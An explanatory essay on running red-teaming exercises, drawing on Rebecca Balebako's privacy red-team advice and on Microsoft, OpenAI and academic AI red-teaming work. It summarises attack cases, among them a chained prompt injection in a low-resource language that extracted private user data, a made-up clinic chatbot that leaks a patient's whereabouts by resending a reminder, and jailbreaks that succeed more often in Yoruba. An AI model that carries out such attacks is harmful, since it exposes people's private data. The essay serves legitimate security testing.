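# Rebecca Balebako on how to run AI red-teaming exercises well

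## Balebako's background and what she means by a red team

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that the people responsible for it can fix the faults. A red team is a group that plays the attacker, with permission, to test how well a system or an organisation withstands attack. Armies had red teams first, and computer security took the idea from them. Rebecca Balebako, a privacy engineer who lectures at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), has worked for years on red teams that target the personal data an organisation holds. She has given detailed public advice on how to run such exercises. Nearly all of it is about privacy, and her research on AI models is recent, so anyone who wants to apply the advice to AI has to start with what she means by a red team.

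### Her career and public statements

Balebako wrote software for about a decade before she turned to privacy. Her university staff profile, ZHAW's *Dr. Rebecca Balebako*, lists developer jobs at Harvard and Stanford between 2001 and 2007, then about three years as an information technology specialist with the Peace Corps in Togo. In the Privacy Pros Podcast episode *Generalist Vs Specialist* (2023), she traces her interest in privacy to a website for Ghanaian farmers and their advisers. She sat behind some users in a cyber café to watch them try a new feature, but they could not log in because the password field hid what they were typing. She asked her manager to make the characters visible. The manager refused, since anyone in a cyber café can read over a user's shoulder. She had no good answer, and the conflict between security and usability led her to a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University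 under Lorrie Cranor, a specialist in usable privacy.

She finished the doctorate in 2014 and worked at RAND, a policy research organisation, until 2018. Her policy work in those years included advising the US Department of Homeland Security on privacy and bias in face recognition. From August 2018 to May 2023 she was a privacy engineer at Google, where she was a manager on the privacy red team for a time. She then founded Balebako Privacy Engineer, a consultancy in Switzerland, and later joined ZHAW. Her listed interests there are privacy engineering, secure AI and the security of code that language models write. She completed a certificate in AI engineering in June 2025.

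Balebako gives her fullest account of red-teaming in an October 2023 interview with the privacy specialist Debra Farber, *Privacy Red Teams, Protecting People & 23andme's Data Leak*, on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast. The Privacy Pros interview from the same month is mostly careers advice, with a few minutes on privacy testing. She also took part in Privado's 45-minute webinar *Introduction to Privacy Red Teaming*, wrote at least three articles for Privado's website, and offered a free e-book on adversarial privacy testing. All of this material is about personal data. Another podcast episode, Sustainable Compliance's *Are Red Teams the secret weapon for privacy and AI*, has AI in its title, but the published description covers only privacy red teams.

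Her work on AI itself is in her research papers. ZHAW lists four conference papers from 2026. The closest to AI red-teaming is a study of attacks on small language models in languages with little training text. Another is titled *The State of Human (Un)Centered AI Security Research*. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) built a pipeline that gives people and language models the same programming exercises, runs their code in identical isolated containers, and checks it automatically. The pipeline examines the security only of code that works, so that broken programs don't distort the comparison. They tried it on thirteen Python exercises. The paper is about the quality of what AI produces, and no one in it acts as an attacker.

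### Red team, blue team, personal data

On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Balebako explains that the term "red team" comes from the military. An army would have some of its own people, the red team, pretend to be the enemy and attack its soldiers, the blue team, to see how they behaved under attack. (Farber had read that "red" referred to Russia in the Cold War. Balebako had heard this too, but had no source for it.) In a company, the blue team is the incident response team, the staff who should notice an attack and deal with it. Balebako treats this team as essential to the idea. Without it, she says, "there's no blue team for the red team to test against".

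Balebako considers a privacy red team one kind of *adversarial privacy test*, which she defines by three requirements. First, the testers must deliberately imitate an adversary with a motive, so a search for mistakes or poor design does not qualify. Second, the adversary must be after personal data, which excludes attacks on the company's finances or trade secrets. Third, the exercise must be a test, so the attack must not hurt the people whose data the company holds. One way to ensure this is to attack a separate database of invented users.

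A privacy red team also needs a specific scope, a specific adversary and a goal. Her example goals are narrow, such as identifying the people in a supposedly anonymous data set or finding the mayor of Boston in it. The team plays through a whole scenario to reach its goal, testing along the way whether the incident response staff notice anything and whether part of the company's data breach plan works. The attack comes between preparation and communication and is, by her account, the smallest of the three stages.

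She has not kept to this definition everywhere. Balebako (2024) draws on what she counts as five years of running privacy red-team exercises in *Identify Privacy Risks with Red Team Testing for Software*, where she gives "adversary" a much wider meaning that can include user error, company error and software bugs. She calls a privacy failure that a company inflicts on itself an "own goal". In her example, a programmer accidentally lets an interface accept an optional extra field, such as a password. The company's code ignores the field, so no document mentions it, but outsiders can still send passwords, and the company's logs store them unnoticed. Because nobody in this example is trying to get anyone's data, checking for the mistake would be ordinary privacy testing under her 2023 definition, whereas the 2024 article treats it as work for a red team.

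The stricter version is better for planning, because a team that has not said whom it is imitating has no basis for deciding what it may try. The wider version suits the place where it appeared, because Privado sells software that scans code for privacy problems, and such software finds programming errors, not attackers. The article proposes checking a company's promises in three steps (read the promise, find the code that implements it, test whether the two agree), and Balebako recommends automated code scanning for the second. Privado also sponsored Farber's podcast, which Balebako mentions in her interview there while suggesting Privado's code analysis as a possible first step that might cost less than a red team. Her general advice to run cheap continuous checks before an expensive simulated attack is sensible whoever sponsors the podcast. But she doesn't compare Privado's product with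 any rival in the article or the interview, so readers should not take her mention of it as the result of an evaluation.

### Features that work as intended

Balebako acknowledges that privacy red teams overlap a good deal with the red teams security departments already have. The main difference she sees is in what the attacker wants. Someone who wants data about people can often get it through a feature that works as intended, which a security red team may not count as a vulnerability. She adds that this depends on the team and its goals, and that security experts have so many system flaws and patches to follow that they can easily overlook privacy.

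She and Farber discuss the leak at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which was in the news when they recorded the interview. The attackers got into accounts by credential stuffing, which means trying passwords that had leaked from other sites. Once inside, they could use a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives. Lists of people by ethnicity, including one of a million Ashkenazi Jews, turned up for sale or exchange on the dark web. As Farber tells it, the company insisted that it had not suffered a breach. The relatives feature had no software fault, but Balebako criticises the use of a username and password as the only protection for information about a vulnerable group. She thinks a privacy red team may have caught the combination where a security team would not. She is speaking in hindsight, and cautiously, but the case shows that her kind of team would look for chains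 that combine faults with working features.

### The doors

Balebako uses the image of a building with many doors to distinguish a red team from a *vulnerability analysis*. In a vulnerability analysis, the testers go through a whole product or feature, try every door, and list the ones that open. A red team goes through the first door that opens and continues towards its goal. It may never try other doors that look easy.

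So a red team's report is a poor guide to how many faults a product has. A vulnerability analysis lists faults, but it doesn't show whether a determined person could use any of them to reach the data, or whether the staff would notice. A company should order a vulnerability analysis to learn what to repair and a red team exercise to learn whether its defences work. Balebako says a vulnerability analysis is often a very good choice.

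Other practitioners define red teaming differently. Meta had a privacy red team before Balebako gave her interviews, and The Register's *Meta privacy red team lead* (2022) reports that the team's manager, Scott Tenaglia, recommended the idea to other large organisations. Renardy (2023), a member of that team, describes two types of operation in *Utilizing Your Red Team For Privacy*. "Privacy adversary emulation" runs across several products, pursues an objective and tests the defences against realistic attackers, which is close to Balebako's own definition. A "product compromise test" stays within one product, and its goal can be to list that product's privacy weaknesses. Balebako would call this a vulnerability analysis, but Meta counts it as red-team work. She herself says that the field has no standards yet, and her vocabulary is best read as one experienced practitioner's, useful because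 it separates two jobs that produce different results.

### How this compares with AI red-teaming

The term is even looser in AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which recounts Microsoft's experience, describes AI red teaming as a practice for probing the safety and security of generative AI systems. That description could cover almost any test. The "Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge" at the hacker conference DEF CON 31 was a bias bounty, a contest to find biased behaviour, according to the show notes of another episode of The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast.

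Researchers mostly use the term more narrowly, to mean writing prompts that get a language model to produce what it should refuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) is a review that began with 433 papers and kept 76. It covers methods for constructing adversarial prompts, collections of such prompts, and pipelines that turn red-teaming into training data. It excludes red-teaming of anything other than language models, including cybersecurity red-teaming. These criteria give a fair picture of what the AI literature calls red-teaming, though they don't settle what the term means for everyone, since a review of language models would naturally exclude other kinds.

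*PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes two usual forms of red-teaming. Human experts write hostile prompts from their knowledge of a subject, or a model repeatedly alters a set of starting prompts to attack the target model. The automated methods tend to work from categories of risk and styles of attack, without considering who the attacker would be.

AI red-teaming often lacks much of what Balebako's definition requires. There is often no particular adversary, so any bad answer in the category will do and there is no single target. No defenders are on watch, so the exercise cannot show whether anyone would have noticed an attack. A tester who gets a harmful answer typically records it and tries the next prompt, as someone checking for every weakness would. By her definitions, then, much AI red-teaming is closer to vulnerability analysis. This is an inference from her terms; she drew the distinction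 when talking about personal data and has not been shown to apply it this way. The match is also imperfect, because a vulnerability analysis is meant to cover a whole product, whereas many AI papers report the share of prompts that succeeded, which measures how easily one weakness can be exploited but not how many weaknesses there are.

There are exceptions, and some people in the field have the same complaint. Microsoft's team does think about attackers, and guides its operations with an ontology of threat models, a common scheme for describing threats to a system. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a foundation for software security, includes conventional security testing in AI red teaming alongside attacks on the model. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a workshop paper, argues that research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions) needs better threat models. It argues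 that the literature focuses too much on using advanced optimisation to find worst-case attacks, and too little on whether the resulting jailbreaks matter for real safety.

An exercise on a company's support chatbot that can look up customer accounts could fully meet Balebako's definition. The testers would play a stalker, one of the adversaries on Renardy's list, trying to find the home address of a customer the company has invented for the test. They would start with only what a stalker would plausibly know and use anything the chatbot reveals in their next step, while the incident response staff work as normal. The same testers could instead send the chatbot five thousand prompts and list the ones that leak something. Either exercise would be called AI red-teaming today, but only the first would show the company whether its staff notice an attack in progress.

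## Deciding whether to run an exercise and setting its scope

### Who should wait

Balebako says on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that an organisation should have a privacy red team only if its privacy work is already fairly mature. If that work is still ad hoc, and nobody has defined a complete system for it, she calls a red team "too easy and too expensive", because the company would be paying specialists to get in through a gap that a checklist could have revealed. Farber adds that a company at this stage may have no process for receiving the findings and fixing them, in which case the exercise would have little point.

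Balebako advises such a company to make its privacy programme systematic and build in the obvious protections before testing them. Even then, she recommends starting with cheaper tests, such as a vulnerability analysis or software that scans the code continuously.

Farber noted that some of the companies building privacy red teams, which include Meta, TikTok, Apple and Google, have been fined over privacy, and asked whether this meant the teams don't work. Balebako thinks the fines probably came first, and that regulators forced these companies to improve their privacy programmes, which put them in a position to use a red team. That is plausible, but it means the list of adopters is no evidence that red teams help, because the companies were changing many other things at the same time.

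People at Meta make similar assumptions. In The Register, Tenaglia addressed his suggestion to large organisations that already run security red teams. Renardy introduces red-teaming through questions that a company might ask if it has a blue team and is confident it meets the rules, but doesn't know how either would fare against a real attacker. Their agreement is weaker evidence because all three formed their views at Google or Meta.

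The condition is hardest to apply to a young company with sensitive data. Balebako also says that any organisation whose database lets someone pick out a vulnerable group has to start thinking about motivated adversaries, and a start-up with health records may be one while its privacy work is still ad hoc. The sensible course is to work out on paper who would want the data and how they might get it, fix any weaknesses this reveals, and leave the simulated attack for later.

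### Preparing the attack

Most of the work in Balebako's three stages comes before and after the attack, although the attack gets the attention because it sounds exciting. Beforehand, the team has to decide whom it is imitating and how to avoid hurting anyone. Afterwards, it has to describe each step it took and persuade the organisation's leaders that the result matters. Even during the attack, team members typically meet every day to share what worked and plan the next day.

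Preparation starts with establishing who the adversary is, what they want, and what they can do. Some organisations already have a threat model that answers these questions. Others realise during preparation that they have never considered who might want their data, and Balebako has seen exercises work either way. The answers change the exercise a good deal. For example, an insider trying to identify people in an anonymised database already has the data, so the exercise tests the anonymisation, whereas a stranger first has to get past the login page. The plan should therefore record what the adversary knows and can access on the first day.

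The team then fixes the scope of the exercise, and Balebako says testers must not go outside it. She doesn't explain the rule at length, but the reason is presumably that the organisation has given permission only for particular systems and methods, so a tester who goes beyond them is an intruder.

Balebako suggests attacking a separate database of synthetic users. This protects real users well, but it can undermine the test of the incident response staff, who watch the live system and may never look at the separate database. To test them, a team has to either send them alerts from that database or place invented accounts on the live system and agree in advance to stop if real data appears.

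### 23andMe

Balebako discussed the 23andMe leak in the month it became public and judged that the login was too weak for such sensitive data. Farber pointed out that a second login step was optional and guessed that the company had wanted to spare customers the trouble.

Regulators later confirmed both points. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that the safeguards were too weak for such sensitive information. About 78% of customers relied on a password alone. The company said it had kept the second login step optional to make the site easier to use, since its customers tended to be older. The regulators answered that it could have offered codes by email or text, which take users little effort. 23andMe made emailed codes the minimum in November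 2023. The company said the attacker got into none of the accounts that had a second step or used a Google or Apple login.

The relatives feature greatly increased the number of people exposed. Between April and September 2023 the attacker broke into 18,222 accounts, roughly one customer in 800. Each account that used the feature showed 1,500 or 5,000 genetic relatives, depending on the subscription, and the attacker reached the data of almost 7 million people, about 380 for every account. A test on a few dozen unrelated synthetic customers would have revealed almost none of this exposure. To reproduce it, the testers would also have had to invent family ties between the customers.

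Balebako claims more broadly in the interview that when a leak reaches the news and the company insists it detected no breach, a privacy red team would probably have found the problem. The 23andMe findings only partly support this, because nobody needed a red team to see that the second login step was optional. In August 2023, while the attack was still going on, the company's chief product officer wrote that codes sent by text or email were "drastically more secure than password alone".

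23andMe's failure to notice the attack is better evidence for Balebako's view. In July the attacker logged in to one account over a million times in a day and crashed the site, and later that month tried to transfer about 400 customer profiles. In August someone wrote to the company claiming to have the data of 10 million customers, and the security staff dismissed the claim as a hoax. The company had monitoring software and staff on call around the clock, but in five months the break-ins set off no alert. The regulators said this was partly because 23andMe had never simulated such an attack and so had not set up its tools to recognise one. A simulated attack could have revealed that problem, whereas a list of weak points in the product would not have.

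But 23andMe did pay for tests. It ran a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they report, and it hired or assigned testers to attack its back-end systems. The testers never tried stolen passwords on the customer login, and the chief security officer told the regulators that the company had not considered this a high risk. The tests had the wrong scope, and a red team might have repeated the mistake, because the managers who overlooked the risk would also have approved the red team's scope. The regulators' remedy was regular attack simulations based on the most likely methods of attack, and the company has since run password attacks against accounts it created for this purpose.

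The UK regulator, the ICO, fined the company £2.31 million, partly because it had no appropriate process for regularly testing its defences against this kind of attack (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). A company that is too immature for a red team can follow Balebako's advice to wait, but if UK data protection law covers it, it cannot put off all testing.

### Checking a promise

Balebako's February 2024 article describes two kinds of privacy failure that companies cause themselves, without an attacker. In one, the legal team believes that the product deletes certain data, but the developers never built the deletion. The other is a programming mistake, such as a stray password field in an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). To an outsider, the company then appears to be collecting passwords without telling anyone.

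Her three-step check of a company's promises can find such mistakes. The tester first finds the promises in the privacy policy, notices and settings. For a website, Balebako suggests starting with the site's statements to visitors about cookies. The tester then finds the code that keeps each promise, which is often difficult and may take a privacy engineer. Finally, the tester captures network traffic with a tool such as Wireshark, intercepts it in transit, or reads the logs, and compares the data with the promise.

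Looking for the code that carries out a promise works better for some promises than others. A promise to delete data after a year should have code that the tester can find and read, but a promise to collect only two pieces of information may have none. A tester who follows the data the program uses will miss the password field, because the program doesn't use it. The final test has to catch the mistake, and watching ordinary traffic will catch it only if somebody happens to send a password. A safer test, which Balebako doesn't spell out, is to look up every field the API accepts, send an invented value in each, and search the logs for those values.

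### Whether her advice is consistent

Balebako widened her definition of an adversary between 2023 and 2024, and her advice on who should run a test also seems to have changed. In 2023 she told organisations with immature privacy work to wait before running one, but she ends her 2024 article by telling readers that they can now run their own privacy red team test.

The practical advice can be reconciled. The promise check needs no incident response staff or elaborate preparation, so it belongs with the cheaper tests she would have a company do first. It also assumes a little maturity, since a company must have made promises before anyone can check them, and the article opens with a company that has spent months on its privacy policies. The results are also useful to a later red team, because a company's own mistake can give an adversary a starting point. Passwords in a log, for example, do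 far more damage once a dishonest employee or an intruder reads them. MITRE's *Privacy Threat Modeling for Everyone* (2024) similarly combines the two kinds of work, offering one model of privacy threats for both imitating adversaries and finding "actions and inactions" that could harm privacy.

The 2023 and 2024 uses of "red team" cannot be reconciled. A manager who knows only the 2024 article could run its three steps, find no problems, and tell the board that the company had passed a red-team exercise, although nobody had attacked anything and the incident response staff had done nothing. It would be better to call the 2024 method a promise check and keep "red team" for the 2023 definition.

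### Starting from the product

Microsoft's AI red team also takes the wider view of who can cause a failure. In the scheme that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the "actor" may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a fault by accident. They advise first deciding what damage could happen in the real world, then looking for the ways it could come about. To identify possible damage, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read instructions in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so testing it with such instructions would waste time. The same model carries little risk as a creative-writing assistant but much more when it summarises patients' records.

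Balebako starts her preparation with the adversary. Microsoft starts with the harm, which is probably better for an AI product because a general-purpose model has too many possible abusers to list. Once the team has chosen a harm, it can narrow it to one scenario by asking Balebako's questions about who would want it and what they could do.

Both approaches involve testing the whole system. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that a team will miss weaknesses if it ignores the databases and filters around the model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input) in a low-resource language, one with little text for training models, to discover the names of internal functions. They used a second injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, then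 ran the script and extracted private user data. Each step made the next possible, much as in Balebako's account of a privacy red team. Microsoft's scheme has headings for the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact, but not for whether the defenders noticed, which Balebako would add.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, would begin much earlier. They distinguish "micro-level" red-teaming of the model from "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system, from the first idea to the system's retirement. They say the red team should ask, before anyone writes code, whether the problem needs AI at all, how adversaries might exploit the system, and what its owners cannot allow it to do. They argue that testing only what a company has already built misses the purpose of red-teaming.

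This appears to contradict Balebako, who wants the protections in place before the red team arrives, but much of the difference is about resources. Even an ad hoc organisation can hold a meeting about what its system must never do, and she would postpone only the simulated attack. The disagreement about scope is more fundamental. Majumdar and colleagues reject the idea that red-teaming is strictly adversarial, and their macro level includes a company's incentives and governance. No team could cover all that with one adversary and one goal. They also offer their proposal without a trial, and they concede that practices from computer security may not transfer to AI. Their list of things the system must never do is still useful for setting a scope, because each item can become the goal of an exercise.

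### An example for one AI product

The following plan is an invented example, not taken from any of these authors. A chain of clinics has a chat assistant, built on a language model, that books and moves appointments. It can read the calendar and send text messages. It must never let a patient's violent former partner find out where the patient will be.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learn the place and time of one invented patient's next appointment |
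| Adversary | A former partner with no technical training, who knows the patient's name and date of birth and still has a phone the couple shared |
| Resources | Ten evenings, a laptop, and advice from public forums |
| In scope | The assistant, the calendar and messages it can reach, and the procedure for recovering a lost login |
| Out of scope | Real patients' records, the clinics' internal network, and any pressure on staff |
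| Protection | Invented patients on the live system; the testers stop and report at once if a real patient's details appear |
| Defenders | The incident response staff work as usual; one manager knows about the test and can end it |

The clinics should do the cheaper work first. If they promise in their privacy notice to delete chats after thirty days, someone can type an invented phrase into the assistant and search the company's systems for it on day thirty-one. If nobody would receive an alert about suspicious requests, then under Balebako's condition the clinics should fix that before they pay for a red-teaming exercise.

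In the exercise, the tester might first ask the assistant directly for the patient's appointment, and the model might refuse every time. The tester could then ask it to resend the reminder to the number on file. That number belongs to the shared phone, and the text gives the clinic's address and the appointment time. Every feature would have worked as designed, and a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

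## Choosing the testers and getting their findings fixed

Testers can only find the problems they think to test for. The attack in the clinic example worked because a couple had once shared a phone. A specialist in language models might never consider that possibility, which someone who has worked with victims of domestic violence might think of at once.

### The mix of skills

On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Balebako advises managers setting up their first privacy red team to hire a mix of privacy and security people. She says the team needs both because not all security experts have privacy training, and she herself could not recognise the latest security vulnerabilities or say which Windows patches a system needs. She would also add someone with usability experience, who can judge whether users will understand a notice or setting and what they will do with it. Someone on the team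 should also be a very good communicator, because leaders will decide what to fix based on how convincing the team is.

The diversity Balebako describes here is in skills, and she doesn't say that testers should also differ in nationality, gender or mother tongue. On the Privacy Pros Podcast she says that the privacy community needs everyone's voice, but she is encouraging people to enter the profession, not advising managers on how to staff a red team.

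A company with mature privacy work and little money can train its existing staff. Security staff can learn about privacy and spend part of their time on it, or privacy engineers can learn to think like attackers. Balebako expects teams to grow in both ways. An AI product would also need someone who knows how language models behave. Her list doesn't include this because she was talking about personal data.

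### Outsiders and insiders

Balebako says a company can hire consultants once or twice a year instead of keeping a permanent team. The consultants would sign a confidentiality agreement and work only within the exercise's scope. In 2023 she expected this contract work to grow before many companies built their own teams. She was running a privacy consultancy at the time, so she had a business interest in companies hiring consultants, but a company that needs only one or two exercises a year would struggle to justify a full-time team.

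Renardy, at Meta, is more doubtful about using outsiders. He warns that purely external engagements can be difficult in privacy work, and he wants trusted colleagues who know the product to help the operation succeed and get its findings fixed. Security testers usually stop when they come across what may be personal data, but a privacy red team is looking for it. Meta's team therefore works with lawyers on procedures for creating test accounts, handling data and deleting what the operation leaves behind. Consultants would need similar rules in their contract, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop them from seeing the data.

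A company can address most of Renardy's objection by pairing the consultants with an employee who knows the product and will stay after they leave.

OpenAI also combines in-house and outside testers. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), in-house testers are useful early on, to work out where outsiders should look, and when legal or intellectual property concerns keep outsiders away. Outsiders contribute knowledge the company lacks. Scientists, for example, tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Outsiders also make the results more credible because they have fewer conflicts of interest, though testers the company selects are only partly independent. They can also have interests of their own, since Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model may give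 testers an unfair advantage in their research or business.

### Testing in other languages

Balebako wrote the 2026 study *Attacking LLMs with low-resource languages: a multilingual evaluation of small open-weight models* with Lampart and Montero for the workshops of ESORICS, a European computer security conference. Anyone can download and run open-weight models. The full title, which ZHAW gives, is not evidence that she recommends multilingual red teams.

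Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) make a better argument for native speakers in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Yoruba has about 42 million speakers, and Pidgin is the most widely used everyday language in Nigeria, but both count as low-resource. For each language, two native speakers independently marked whether each answer was harmful, whether it engaged with the request, and whether the model had understood the request.

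The models refused up to 69% of the requests in English and as few as 0% in Yoruba. But most of them understood little of the Yoruba, so they often failed to produce anything harmful. Suppose a model understands 30 out of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 15. Its score of 15% would sound fairly safe, although it failed on half of the requests it understood and might do worse as its Yoruba improved. A tester who can't read Yoruba could easily miss this. Despite the models' poor comprehension, attacks on most of them succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. The largest gap was 23 percentage points, for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba.

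None of the six was a leading model by the time the study appeared, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best systems. But the measurement problem remains for any language a model handles poorly, and training on more languages doesn't solve it. Aya 101's training covered 101 languages, including African ones, yet the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

Companies often use another language model to judge the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Anyanwu and colleagues describe such judges as close to human level in English but unreliable in languages the judges themselves handle poorly. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating the judge for each language before using it. Published research offers limited help with that. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*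 (2026) covers 33 papers, and only eight of them have low-resource languages as at least half of their languages. A company would probably still need native speakers, at least to check a sample of the automated judge's decisions.

### Does background matter too?

Anyanwu and colleagues wrote more than half of their requests themselves, because existing English collections didn't adequately cover harms specific to Nigeria, such as stereotypes about its ethnic groups and false claims about its elections. A translator could have translated the English collections perfectly into Yoruba without noticing the gap. This is good evidence for having people who know a place write and judge the tests. The study didn't compare teams, so it doesn't show that a mixed team finds more problems than a uniform one.

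Ahmad and colleagues don't make that comparison either. They say the ideal mix of outside testers depends on the product and may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized testers from fields such as natural science and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and biased depictions mattered more. Their most concrete example of a benefit comes from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. The testers' range of voices and accents helped OpenAI build tests of how the model performs for different speakers.

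It makes sense, then, to choose testers based on who will use the product and who could get hurt. The clinics would want a speaker of each of their patients' main languages and an adviser from a domestic violence charity. A team that varied in age and nationality but lacked these testers would be less useful.

Recruiting people for their background can also harm them. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and dealing with harmful content can cause psychological harm, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Balebako's rule that a test must not hurt anyone is about the people in the data, so an AI team needs to extend it to the testers.

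Even a well-chosen group may have little influence. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers object that such events let the public evaluate only systems a company has already built, with no say in those still in development. They also ask who gets to define what counts as bad behaviour by a model. Ahmad and colleagues report that internal teams at OpenAI generally draw up the initial list of what to test, which outsiders can then broaden. After testing, the company checks whether its existing policies cover each finding. If none does, it decides whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave.

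Singh and colleagues still think public events can teach people about living with AI and its failures. A company that wants more than education could invite one or two of the outside testers to the meeting that sets the scope, where they can help decide what the system must never do.

### Writing down what happened

Balebako says that a red team has to explain what it did, whereas programmers can show they did good work with code that passes its tests. The explaining begins during the attack, at daily meetings where each member has to summarise the day's work for the others.

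Balebako wants the final account to include a detailed record of the steps the team took, whether or not they succeeded. It should also explain to the organisation's leaders how the steps fit together, why the result is bad and why they should fix it. She doesn't say why the failed steps belong in the record, but they show which defences held and save the next team from unknowingly repeating the work.

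For the clinics, the detailed record might read: "On the first evening, the tester asked for the appointment six times, and the assistant refused each time. On the second evening, the tester asked for the reminder again, and the assistant texted it to the shared phone. No alert reached the response staff." The version for the board would be shorter: "A violent former partner who kept an old phone could find out when and where a patient will be. It takes two evenings and no technical skill, and we would not notice."

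OpenAI's testers usually document each finding in a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. This format suits single bad answers better than it would suit the clinic's assistant, where a request to resend a reminder and a polite confirmation look harmless unless the reader also knows who has the phone. Ahmad and colleagues expect documentation to change as conversations get longer and models call other systems. Balebako's record of a chain of steps is a reasonable starting point for such cases.

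But separate prompts are easier to reuse. After outside testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's protections, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand some of their prompts into a larger set for automated tests. On the Privacy Pros Podcast, Balebako compares privacy tests to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for pieces of code. Writing a test documents what should happen, in a form engineers understand. The clinics could turn the resent reminder into a check that runs whenever someone changes the assistant, to see whether the fault has come back.

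### A promise to fix things

Balebako tells managers to get their leaders' full support before they set up a team, including a commitment to fix whatever the team finds. She considers the politics and the funding crucial. The 23andMe case supports her advice. An executive there already knew that passwords alone were the weaker protection, but the company was slow to act, so another report of the same weakness might have changed nothing.

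The commitment is unrealistic if taken literally, because leaders can't know in advance how much money and time a repair will take, and some findings turn out to be disagreements about what the product should do. Leaders could more realistically promise to name one person responsible for the findings, set aside money and engineers' time, and set a date by which each finding will have either a repair or a written reason for leaving it, signed by someone senior. Ahmad and colleagues go further and say that red-teaming needs thresholds set from outside and ways of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers. That would help where leaders make the promise sincerely but later don't want to pay for the repairs.

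### The photo that stayed

Balebako tells Farber, who had been excited about bug bounties for privacy, that they are unexpectedly expensive. They seem cheaper than a team because the company pays only for results, but someone has to evaluate every report, and each report documents a possible risk that the company now knows about.

Balebako invents a photo-sharing app that promises to delete photos after seven days. A user reports that an old photo is still there. The company finds that the user had saved the photo as a favourite, which the company had taken to mean the user wanted to keep it. The user had assumed it would still be deleted. Both assumptions are reasonable, and it isn't clear whether the fault is in the feature or in how the company described it, or whether engineers should drop their other work to deal with it.

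Security teams can settle many such arguments with a shared scoring system for vulnerabilities. Balebako says people argue about the system, but the field has more or less agreed to use it. Privacy had no equivalent when she spoke. She thinks an agreed score would let companies judge reports faster, and that without one they are "just sitting on risk". She may expect too much of a score. The company could use one to rate the photo problem as minor, but not to work out what the seven-day promise meant. OpenAI has much the same difficulty when a tester reports an AI answer that no existing policy covers.

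Some of these reports are avoidable. The photo case is close to what Balebako later called an own goal. A company that first checked its promises using her three steps might notice that favourites were an exception and say so in the app, and it would then pay outsiders for fewer reports based on misunderstandings.

Her other explanation is cultural. Privacy grew largely out of legal work, and lawyers can be wary of documenting potential problems, while engineers tend to write a problem down and then decide what to do about it. She is careful not to call the legal habit wrong, but she thinks a privacy bounty will be very hard to run where people would rather not know about a problem.

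### Meta's four questions

Without an agreed score, a team can at least ask the same questions every time. Renardy lists four that Meta's privacy red team considers for its findings:

- How does the abuse scale?
- Does the company have to report the finding to a regulator?
- Does the product behave as customers expect?
- What kind of detection could identify past or future abuse?

In the photo case, nobody is abusing anything, so scale and detection hardly matter. The problem is what customers expect, and the company should probably reword the promise or warn people when they save a favourite. At 23andMe, scale would have mattered most, because each stolen login exposed hundreds of other customers.

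In the clinic example, finding one patient through one shared phone barely scales, so a team that gave the first question the most weight might rank the fault low, even though the patient could be killed. Renardy doesn't say that scale should outweigh the rest, and he names stalkers among the adversaries, but a team using his list should add a question about the worst that could happen to one person. The four questions don't produce a score, so two companies could answer them honestly and still disagree about what to fix first.

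### Keeping the results from a court

Lawyers have practical reasons for the caution that Balebako describes. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out that good red-teaming produces extensive records, which someone who later sues the company may use to show that it knew about a flaw. They suggest protecting some of the work with attorney-client privilege, the US rule that keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court when their purpose is legal advice. When they wrote, President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force and no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red-teaming.

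They recommend that the business keep running ordinary tests of how well the system works, while a separate team, preferably under outside lawyers, tests for specific legal risks, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. This approach is based on how the retailer Target responded to a data breach. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court accepted that the second was privileged. Bringing a lawyer into routine testing doesn't make it privileged.

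The advice conflicts with Balebako's on several points. She wants anyone who reads the report to understand why it matters, whereas Eichen and colleagues would give privileged findings to as few employees as possible, and only to those who need them to deal with the legal risk. They also consider it safest to tell regulators and the public little or nothing about the results, because a company that discloses some of them can lose its protection for the rest. OpenAI has published details of its red-teaming when launching several models. The engineer who has to repair the clinic's assistant would need the steps of the attack, which a summary written to reveal nothing would leave out.

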